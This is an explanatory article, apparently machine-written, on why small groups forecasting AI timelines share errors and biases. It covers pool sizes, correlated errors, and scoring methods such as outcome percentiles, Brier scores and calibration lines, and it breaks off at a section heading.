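# Systematic biases in AI timeline forecasts from small groups of forecasters

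## What AI timeline forecasts are and who makes them

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A full forecast is a probability distribution, either over the date AI reaches a milestone or over the level it reaches by a given date. Governments, companies and research funders consult these forecasts when deciding how soon to prepare for machines that can do most human work. Many of the best-known forecasts come from small groups, such as a few people who write a scenario together, a team with a good forecasting record, or a panel of dozens or hundreds of people recruited from similar circles. The members of such a group can all be wrong in the same way, which makes their combined forecast look more reliable than it is.

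### Dates, levels and the curve behind them

A forecaster can pick a milestone and estimate when AI will reach it. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland's median was 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028. A forecaster can also pick a date and estimate how far AI will have progressed by then. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict the best score any AI would reach in 2025 on each of five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), and the combined revenue of three AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new round.

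A forecast of a date and a forecast of a level can express the same probability when the quantity can only rise, as the record score on a test does. The chance that the record is at least 80% at the end of 2025 equals the chance that AI first reaches 80% by then. If T is the first date at which the record reaches level x, and X is the record at date t, then P(T ≤ t) = P(X ≥ x). For a quantity that can fall, such as revenue, the equality holds only if X is the highest value reached by date t.

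In principle, anyone who forecasts a date has a cumulative curve in mind, which gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each year. The forecasting team Samotsvety (2023) published its members' individual forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. One member gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, 35% by 2030, 50% by 2037, 73% by 2050, 90% by 2075 and 91% by 2100. Joined on a graph, these six points form a cumulative curve, which can flatten but never fall. The median is the year when the curve crosses 50%, here 2037. The chance of arrival within a period is the difference between two points, so this member gave AGI a 38% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2050. A curve need not reach 100%. Another member named no year for 90%, because a catastrophe might permanently prevent AGI.

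AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025, describes AI overtaking humans at all tasks during 2027. Its authors considered that the single most likely year, but their medians were later. The two are often confused. A forecaster's most likely year comes before their median when their probability curve climbs steeply at first and then has a long tail.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked each AI researcher for three estimates of when a milestone would be reached. Half of the respondents received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that the milestone would be reached by each. The other half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma curve, a rising curve with two adjustable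 parameters, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The group's "50% date" is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, which generally differs from the average of the members' own 50% dates. A gamma curve always rises toward 100%, so it cannot represent someone who thinks the milestone may never come.

### What counts as human-level AI

Two definitions from that survey appear throughout the literature. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury duty. Forecasts of either one are for the date when machines could do the work, whether or not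 anyone uses them.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a world with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should already have full automation of labor (FAOL) or be close to it. Yet the surveyed researchers put FAOL decades later than HLMI. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while respondents to the FAOL question had first considered four particular occupations, including truck driver and AI researcher.

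Even careful readers sometimes misread these terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, at one point uses HLMI in an older and much less demanding sense, under which machines need only match an ordinary person in most lines of work. It also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instructions ruled out.

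Samotsvety changed its target between two rounds of forecasts. In September 2022 its members estimated the probability of AI that transforms the economy about as profoundly as cheap substitutes for all human labor would. By January 2023 they were forecasting a machine that could pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify it and its human opponent is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. The probabilities were somewhat higher in the second round. The team attributed the increase to more thinking, a different style of reasoning and more experience with current systems, and did not list the new definition as a cause.

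### Four kinds of forecaster

A forecaster pool is the group of people whose forecasts are collected and combined. Some pools consist of superforecasters, people selected for a record of accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for anyone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The tournament and the site both dealt mostly with geopolitics. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, there is only limited evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects like AI or to distant dates.

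Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and few have any record as forecasters. Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in the previous year, and they warn that these people are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

Volunteer forecasters choose whether to take part and often which questions to answer, as anyone with an account can on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. AI Digest recruited most respondents to its 2025 survey through its posts on X and its newsletter, which drew a particular group of people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths of those had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Open surveys can also attract few forecasters. Metaculus hosted the same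 questions, and its page for the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* at one point listed 15 forecasters on a hard mathematics benchmark and 8 on company revenue.

The smallest groups of forecasters are author teams. AI 2027 has five named authors, one of whom, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite the others' material in a livelier style. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, but the dates remained the authors' best guess. Their method still leaves room for personal judgment. For the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author chose how much weight to give three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding.

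Two forecasting tournaments fall between these extremes. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned one from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money, and Prieto (2023) analysed the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. In the other, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Its organisers describe it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For the AI Digest survey, the count comes from *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025).

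| Pool | Size | How members came in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 5 authors | Wrote the scenario together | AI 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 11 in September 2022, 8 in January 2023 | Invitation, mostly for accuracy, sometimes through friends | Samotsvety |
| Metaculus AI tournament, from 2019 | 25 to 100 per question | Volunteers, with prizes | Prieto |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Recruited by the organisers | Forecasting Research Institute |
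| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from 2025 | Over 300 experts and 60 superforecasters | Recruited by the organisers | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | 421 | Volunteers, mostly via X and a newsletter | Binksmith and colleagues |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 | Published in six leading AI venues | Grace and colleagues |

Every group in the table except the last is small by the standards of survey research, and the total counts overstate how many people answered each question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, of the 169 people in the 2022 tournament, only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered the question about the date of advanced AI. Just nine of those experts were AI specialists. In the large survey in the last row, 1,714 researchers answered the question about high-level machine intelligence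 (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). Each of the 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, drew about 250 answers.

### Small in effect

A group of forecasters can also hold fewer independent opinions than it has members if they have read the same things, trained in the same places or come to hold the same views. Samotsvety (2022) discloses this kind of overlap in unusual detail. Most of its eleven forecasters had read a long report on the risk of power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the team had discussed it section by section in weekly meetings. Some members had joined through social connections, which tilted the group toward effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

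As a check, the team computed a second set of combined forecasts from the five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before they joined. These five gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with 32% for the whole team, but a 77% chance by 2100, compared with 73%. Prior involvement in the movement therefore made little difference, and not in a consistent direction. This is mildly reassuring about the movement's influence on the forecasts, but much less so about the influence of the shared reading, which most of the team had done by then.

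The pools of forecasters also overlap. Lifland co-founded Samotsvety and AI Digest, co-wrote AI 2027, and helped write AI Digest's survey. Romeo Dean, another AI 2027 author, also worked on the survey. Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. Because of this overlap, agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be, though the overlap doesn't make any of the forecasts wrong.

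### Bias, shared error and noise

Suppose five relatives drive together to visit their grandmother every Sunday, and each guesses beforehand how long the trip will take. One Sunday they guess 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 minutes, but the trip takes 90 because a bridge is out and none of them knew.

The scatter of the guesses around 60 minutes is noise, which averaging cancels because some relatives guessed high and others low. The 30-minute gap between the average guess and the real trip is shared error, which averaging does not remove. Asking five more relatives who follow the same local news would not have helped, but asking a neighbour from across the river might have.

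One Sunday isn't enough to show whether the family also has a systematic bias, which is an error in the same direction that persists over many trips. If their guesses over a year average 10 minutes too short because they always forget about parking, their bias is 10 minutes. On the day of the bridge, that bias accounted for 10 of the 30 minutes they missed, and the bridge caused the rest. Anyone who had kept a record of the trips could have added 10 minutes to the next guess, but couldn't have used the record to predict the delay at the bridge.

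An AI forecast is too slow if AI progressed more than the forecaster expected, and too fast if it progressed less. A pool of forecasters that was too slow on one benchmark has made a shared error. If the pool is too slow on many questions, bias becomes the more likely explanation. However, a single advance can raise scores on many benchmarks in the same year, so ten misses may all have the same cause.

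### Why the evidence comes from nearer milestones

Distinguishing bias from bad luck requires resolved questions, meaning ones whose outcomes are known and recorded. There are hardly any for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and add that AI experts necessarily have no track record on AGI in particular.

The early part of a forecast curve can be checked as years pass, but it provides little evidence about the forecaster's accuracy. Three of Samotsvety's eight members gave AGI a 10% chance by 2025. If 2025 ended without AGI, that result would barely distinguish their forecast from one of 1%, because they had given that outcome a 90% chance. The much larger probabilities for the 2030s and 2040s cannot be checked yet.

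Forecasters also need a way to agree that a milestone has arrived. One question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Forecasting platforms prefer criteria that anyone can verify, which makes their definitions of milestones narrower. Sarma and colleagues argue that narrower definitions are easier to meet, so dates on such platforms are probably earlier than dates from surveys with broader definitions.

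By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, with the next batch due in 2030. Most of the forecasting errors that can be measured therefore come from concrete questions about benchmark scores, the price and supply of computing power, company revenue, and numbers of papers, which resolve within months or a few years.

Forecasting HLMI from benchmark scores takes a further argument, and forecasters disagree about it. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks track progress toward human-level AI, and much less is about how fast scores will rise. Two people who disagree in this way could make the same forecasts for next year's benchmarks, end up with the same track record, and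 still differ by decades about when HLMI will arrive.

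## Theory: which errors averaging removes and which it leaves

Suppose n people each forecast the year in which AI will reach some milestone. The likely error in the average of their forecasts depends on four numbers, one of which is n. Once n exceeds about a dozen, it is usually the least important of the four.

### The error of an average

A forecaster's error is the number of years by which the forecast misses. Person i's error is b + c + dᵢ, where b is the systematic bias, c is a one-off error that the forecasters share and that averages zero over many questions, and dᵢ is that person's noise.

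The spread, s, is the standard deviation of one member's error around b, so s² is the variance of c + dᵢ. The correlation between two members' errors, r, is the fraction of s² that comes from c, so c has variance rs² and each dᵢ has variance (1 − r)s².

Averaging leaves b and c untouched, because every member has them. The dᵢ are independent of one another, so their average has variance (1 − r)s²/n. Since b is fixed, and the other parts average zero and vary independently, the squares simply add up:

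expected squared error = b² + rs² + (1 − r)s²/n = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the last part shrinks as n grows. If r is 1, the bracket equals 1 and averaging does not reduce the error. If r is 0, the bracket equals 1/n, so a large enough pool has almost no error left except its bias.

The table uses a hypothetical pool with a bias of 3 years, a spread of 4 years and a correlation of 0.3. The typical error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the expected squared error.

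| Forecasters | Bias, b² | One-off shared error, rs² | Noise, (1 − r)s²/n | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 25.0 | 5.0 years |
| 8 | 9 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 15.2 | 3.9 years |
| 40 | 9 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 14.1 | 3.8 years |
| 400 | 9 | 4.8 | 0.03 | 13.8 | 3.7 years |

Going from one forecaster to eight reduces the typical error by more than a year, while adding another 392 reduces it by about two more months. If the organiser could instead remove the bias from the eight forecasts, their typical error would fall from 3.9 years to 2.5.

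The members of a real pool don't all have the same bias, so b is the average of their biases, and a member who tends to forecast too early partly offsets one who tends to forecast too late. Recruiting from different circles can therefore reduce b as well as r, while recruiting more people from the same circle reduces neither.

### How many independent forecasters a pool is worth

The same arithmetic gives a pool's effective number of forecasters: how many people with uncorrelated errors, but the same bias and spread, would produce an equally accurate average. The average of m such people has variance s²/m. Setting that equal to s²[r + (1 − r)/n] gives

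m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.3, eight forecasters are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and 400 are equivalent to 3.3. The equivalent number, m, can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.33, however large the pool. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) argue in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. In the example, a ninth forecaster reduces the typical error by about a week.

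Real correlations are often higher than 0.3. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which agreement between experts depends heavily on the correlation among the pieces of evidence they use. Two experts who rely on different evidence will still agree if that evidence is correlated. In one earlier study the paper cites, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine each used the same five facts to forecast how many pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

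Not all of these correlations are between forecasters' errors, which are what r is calculated from. Two good forecasters will agree partly because both are close to the truth, and that agreement does no harm. But if errors correlated at 0.8, a pool of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.25 independent forecasters. Nobody can calculate r for forecasts of human-level AI, because the errors are not yet known.

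Pool size still matters in some cases. If a pool has no bias and a correlation of only 0.05, going from 8 people to 400 cuts the typical error in the example from 1.6 years to 0.9. Size also matters when individual answers are very noisy, as they may be when people answer an unfamiliar question in a minute or two. If the bias and the one-off shared error stay as in the table but the noise variance is 100 instead of 11.2, the typical error is 5.1 years with 8 people and 3.7 with 400.

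The third case is a median based on only a few answers, like those of the nine AI specialists who gave a date for advanced AI in the 2022 tournament. The median of nine answers is the fifth in order. If the nine were a random draw from a wider group of specialists, we could be about 96% confident only that the wider group's median lies between the second-lowest and second-highest answers. For AI dates, that gap can be decades. More answers would give a more precise estimate of what such specialists believe, but would not show whether they are right.

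### Seeing one another's answers

Forecasters' errors become more correlated when they adjust toward each other. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for every estimate close to the truth, with no reward for agreeing. Between rounds, they saw no one else's answers for two of the questions, their group's average from the previous round for another two, and all of their group's earlier estimates for the remaining two.

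When the students could see other answers, their estimates converged strongly, but the group's average got hardly any closer to the truth. When they couldn't, neither the spread of their estimates nor the accuracy of the average changed much. As the estimates converged, their range narrowed so that the truth lay closer to its edge, and sometimes outside it. Yet the students who had seen others' answers became more confident.

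Lorenz and colleagues measured the diversity of answers, not r, but the formula shows what convergence does. Suppose the eight forecasters in the table learn their group's average and all adopt it. The average doesn't change, so its typical error stays at 3.9 years, while each member's typical error falls from 5.0 years to 3.9. The correlation rises from 0.3 to 1. An outsider may mistake the eight identical answers for independent confirmation, although every forecaster has just adopted the same average.

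The average is less accurate if the eight forecasters adopt the view of one prominent member who is no more accurate than the rest. It then has that person's typical error, 5.0 years, so averaging eight forecasts is no better than using one. A report or scenario that everyone has read could have the same effect on a pool of AI forecasters, unless it is more accurate than the views it replaces.

Forecasters' answers can become correlated even if they never see each other's. In *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan scored volunteers on 29 traits, including demographics and personality, and had them forecast eight geopolitical events before and after searching online on their own. More similar people had more correlated forecasts after the search, but not before it. The study covered only eight events, but the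 result is consistent with similar people finding similar information.

Contact between forecasters is not always harmful. The students in Zurich saw only numbers, but forecasters who exchange reasons can learn relevant facts they had missed. The best evidence that teamwork can reduce bias comes from a tournament in which teams exchanged reasons.

### When a crowd is wise

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random, where some members may be more likely to be picked than others. Its condition for wisdom uses the same quantities as the formula above, but allows each member to have a different bias, spread and correlation with the others.

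The expected squared error of a group's simple average is never larger than that of a member picked at random, if every member is equally likely to be picked. Suppose Ann's forecast dates are always 1 year too late and Bob's are always 9 years too late. Their average is 5 years too late, for a squared error of 25. Picking one of them by coin toss gives an expected squared error of (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so averaging reduces the expected squared error even though both forecasters are biased in the same direction.

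The simple average can have a larger expected error than a single picked member if the picks favour more skilled forecasters. Someone who knows their records and picks Ann nine times in ten has an expected squared error of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9, well below the simple average's 25. Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that some weighting chosen in advance will always give the crowd a lower expected squared error than the picks. Weighting each member by their chance of being picked works. Giving Ann 90% of the weight and Bob 10% produces a forecast 1.8 years too slow, with a squared error of 3.2.

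The sampling in this result refers only to how one picks the individual to compare with the crowd, not to how an organiser recruits the pool. The result is therefore not a finding about crowds with unrepresentative members. Recruitment matters through its effect on b and r.

A crowd can be wise in this sense and still be badly wrong. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the experimenters had manipulated the bettors' information to increase their bias. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it was still wiser than its members. Similarly, a pooled forecast of AI timelines could be more accurate than nearly all the individual forecasts in it and still be off by a decade.

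A pool of forecasters gains most from adding someone whose judgments correlate negatively with the others', so that this person tends to be too high when the rest are too low. A less skilled forecaster who thinks differently can therefore improve the average more than a better one who thinks like everyone else. How much skill is worth giving up depends on the correlations, which an organiser can estimate only from past forecasts.

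### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error differently, for yes-or-no questions. In its example, a forecaster gives the probability that a fair coin tossed twice lands heads both times.

- A forecaster who knows nothing more should say 25%. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary because they contain information.
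- A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% before any toss. That is bias.
- A forecaster who learns two results, without realising that one belongs to an unrelated coin, says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts are right on average, and they follow the outcome exactly as closely as those of the forecaster who saw only the first toss. But their variance is three times as large, 0.1875 instead of 0.0625. The extra 0.125 is noise.

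In the model, each real event has a hidden score, Z*, that sums up everything bearing on it. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Z is a forecaster's impression of that score. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*. Information is the covariance of Z and Z*, which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing relevant to 1 for someone who knows everything relevant. Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance. Researchers can estimate these quantities from many forecasts with known outcomes, but not from a single forecast.

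Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from the IARPA tournament, made 30 days before each question was settled. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). By their estimate, removing all noise would cut the average score by about half, removing bias by about a quarter, and supplying all the missing information by the last quarter. Most groups were biased toward change, giving too much probability to departures from the status quo.

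The tournament's organisers randomly assigned some participants to training in probability and some to teams. The training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although it was meant to reduce biases. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, and the reduction was modest. The teams debated their forecasts, and the organisers had warned them about groupthink, which may explain why contact between forecasters helped them but not the Zurich students.

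Noise in this model includes errors that averaging doesn't remove. If two forecasters both rely on the same irrelevant news story, the resulting error counts as noise in the model, but averaging their forecasts leaves it in place because they share it. All the forecasters in a pool can also lack the same information. So even if noise makes up half the problem, as estimated, a big enough crowd wouldn't necessarily solve half of it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, and that going from 5 forecasters to 75 added little.

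These proportions come from geopolitical questions that stayed open for six months at most, and there is no good reason to expect the same split for the date of human-level AI. Within the tournament, teamwork reduced bias more 60 days before the outcome than just before it. This hints that bias matters more at longer range, but it is weak evidence about forecasts made 20 years ahead.

### A test on professional economists

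The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' quarterly predictions of output, unemployment and other indicators since 1968. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) tests whether the economists' errors cancel out, using 8,650 of the survey's collective forecasts, each the average of a few dozen individual ones.

If forecasters are unbiased and independent, the spread of their answers indicates how far their average is likely to be from the truth. For example, if 36 forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard deviation of their average is 6/√36 = 1 point, so the average should be within about 2 points of the truth 95% of the time. Only 5% of averages should miss by more than the margin calculated this way, but 85% of those in the survey did.

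Reia and Fontanari take this as evidence that many of the forecasts are biased. It is evidence of shared error, but the test cannot separate systematic bias from one-off errors that the economists had in common. A recession that nobody predicted would make an unbiased panel fail. By the formula above, a panel of 37 unbiased forecasters whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would fail about 63% of the time, and a correlation of about 0.74 would produce the 85% failure rate without any bias. The test also does not use the direction of the errors, so it cannot show whether they persist from one quarter to the next.

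A follow-up by Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, indicates roughly how much error the economists share. Over 15,455 collective forecasts, the average forecast missed by about 20% and a randomly chosen economist's by about 22%. Such a small gain from averaging some 35 forecasts implies, very roughly, that four-fifths of the typical economist's squared error was shared. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari consider it reasonable to treat the forecasts as independent because the economists do not see each other's predictions. That seems too generous, since the economists all see the same economic data.

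These economists predict familiar quantities, have decades of data and learn the outcome within about a year, yet the spread of their forecasts still greatly understates their error. People forecasting human-level AI have none of those advantages, so if eight of them name years close together, their agreement is no guide to how far off they may be. The economists' record cannot show whether AI forecasts are too late or too early, or by how much, because that requires AI forecasts with known outcomes.

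## How bias is measured against outcomes

Some ways of comparing a forecast with its outcome show only how far a pool missed, not in which direction. Suppose a pool forecasts the record score on a test of AI ability one year ahead. The record was 40% a year ago and is 52% today. The pool's median forecast is 60%, its 75th percentile is 68% and its 90th percentile is 78%. A year later, the record is 72%.

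### Signed error

The simplest measure is the outcome minus the median forecast, here 72 − 60 = +12 points. A positive error means AI progressed faster than forecast. For dates, the error is the median forecast minus the outcome, so that a positive error means the same thing. If the median was 2032 and AI reached the milestone in 2028, the signed error is 2032 − 2028 = +4 years.

Averaging many signed errors gives an estimate of bias. A pool with errors of +12, −12, +8 and −8 points misses by 10 points on average but shows no bias, because the errors cancel out. A pool whose four forecasts are each 10 points too slow also misses by 10 points on average, but its errors are all in the same direction, so its estimated bias is 10 points.

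Signed errors are easy to understand but hard to combine. Points, years and dollars have no common unit. Even points on one test aren't equivalent, because a rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the remaining failures, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half. Signed errors also don't reflect how sure the forecasters were. A 12-point miss is unremarkable if the pool gave a wide range but a serious failure if it gave a narrow one.

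### The outcome percentile

The outcome percentile, which is the share of the forecast distribution below the actual outcome, deals with both problems. In the example, 72% lies four-tenths of the way from the 75th percentile (68%) to the 90th (78%), so the outcome is at about the 81st percentile (75 + 0.4 × 15). Under the pooled forecast, a score this high or higher had about a 19% chance.

A high percentile should always mean more progress than forecast, so when a lower number means more progress, as with a price or an arrival date, the scorer subtracts the percentile from 100. Prieto did this when analyzing the Metaculus tournament (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

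If a pool is calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should fall below its 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on, so a histogram of the outcomes' percentiles should be flat. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes the shapes that miscalibration produces. Bias usually makes the histogram slope, so if a pool forecasts too little progress, outcomes pile up toward 100. Overconfidence makes it U-shaped, because too many outcomes land at the extremes, and needlessly wide forecasts make it bulge in the middle.

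Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether outcomes are spread evenly across the forecast percentiles. It finds the largest gap between the share of outcomes below each percentile and the share one would expect. A rougher check for bias alone is the average percentile, which should be near 50. With ten independent outcomes, the average for a calibrated pool will fall outside 32 to 68 only about 5% of the time.

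A pool can pass such a test and still be biased. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts were too slow on benchmarks and too fast on computing power and numbers of papers, but these biases cancelled, so the percentiles were evenly spread across all questions combined. Scoring each category separately avoids this, provided the scorer picks the categories beforehand, because with enough categories, one will look biased by chance.

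### Brier and logarithmic scores

A yes-or-no question has no outcome percentile, so scorers usually use the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Metaculus points out that always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so 80% scores 0.22 and 20% scores 1.61. Metaculus reverses the sign, so higher is better. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most on near-certain forecasts that fail. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 5% and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are 0.90 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 4.6. A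 forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later success can offset. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) notes that scorers can adjust the formula to avoid this.

The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts. It treats the forecast as many yes-or-no forecasts (will the record be at most 50%? at most 51%?) and adds up their Brier scores.

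All three scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.25.

Brier and logarithmic scores don't show the direction of an error. Suppose two pools each forecast whether AI will reach each of ten capability levels by the end of the year. The first gives every level a 30% chance, and AI reaches seven. The second gives every level a 70% chance, and AI reaches three. Both pools have an average Brier score of 0.37 and the same logarithmic score, even though the first expected much less progress than occurred and the second expected much more.

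A score also depends on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions. Metaculus averaged 0.207 on 64 AI questions, and it calculated that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than that on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%. A poor score may therefore mean only that the true probabilities were close to 50%.

### The calibration line

To recover the direction from yes-or-no forecasts, a scorer can fit a line that relates the stated probabilities to how often the events happened. The line is fitted to log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4 and 50% is odds of 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of that number, which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The line is

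log-odds of the event happening = α + β × (log-odds of the forecast)

Perfect calibration means an intercept, α, of 0 and a slope, β, of 1. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, which applies the line to medical risks, gives the usual interpretation of other values. A positive intercept suggests that events happen more often than forecast, and a negative one suggests they happen less often. A slope below 1 suggests overconfidence, and a slope above 1 suggests underconfidence. If "yes" means more AI progress on every question, a positive intercept means the pool predicted too little progress.

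| Stated probability | Actual frequency if α = 0.69, β = 1 (too slow) | Actual frequency if α = 0, β = 0.5 (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 75% |

An intercept of 0.69 doubles the odds of every forecast, and a slope of 0.5 pulls every forecast toward 50%. With the slope fixed at 1, the two pools with identical Brier scores have intercepts of +1.69 and −1.69.

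Estimating the slope of the line precisely takes a lot of data. Prieto fitted a line to 23 yes-or-no questions from an earlier Metaculus series. In the form used here, the slope was about 2, which suggests underconfidence, but the 95% interval ran from about 1 (perfect calibration) to 7. If an organiser uses a fitted line to adjust new forecasts, the uncertainty in its slope carries over to the adjusted forecasts.

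### Simple baselines and the pace of progress

Comparing a miss of 12 points with mechanical forecasts helps to show whether it was a poor result or about the best anyone could have managed. The "no change" baseline assumes that the record will stay at 52%, and it misses by 20 points. Trend extrapolation adds last year's gain of 12 points to get 64%, and it misses by 8. The pool did better than the first and worse than the second. Its forecasters would have been closer if they had extrapolated the trend, so at least part of their shared error was avoidable, while the remaining 8 points were progress beyond the trend.

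How accurate forecasts appear depends on the baseline they are compared with. Metaculus compared its numerical forecasts with a uniform distribution, which treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. Anyone who knows the current value should be able to beat that. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat when things move slowly or the event is rare, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives this as one reason individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it. To extrapolate a trend, a scorer must choose how many past years to use and whether to extend a straight line or a constant growth rate. A scorer who makes those choices after seeing the outcome can make almost any pool look good or bad.

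The "pace of progress" ratio divides actual progress by forecast progress over the same period. The pool expected AI to gain 8 points in a year and it gained 20, so the pace was 20/8 = 2.5 times the forecast. Comparing times gives the same ratio if the record rose steadily, because it then gained the expected 8 points in 0.4 years instead of one (1/0.4 = 2.5). The two methods can disagree when progress is uneven.

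The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses such a ratio and estimates that progress on quantitative metrics ran at roughly 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Ratios suit a scenario, which has a single path and no probabilities, and they put points and dollars on one scale. But when the expected gain is tiny, a small miss produces a very large ratio. Averages can also mislead, because paces of 2 and 0.5 are equal and opposite errors but average 1.25 rather than 1.

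The ratio also depends on the starting level. The AI 2027 forecasters later lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their old estimate for the start of the year, so measured from the old starting level there was almost no progress. The average pace also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned computing power, and counting each prediction equally gave an average pace of 75%, higher than the result of averaging over categories.

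### Milestones that arrive early

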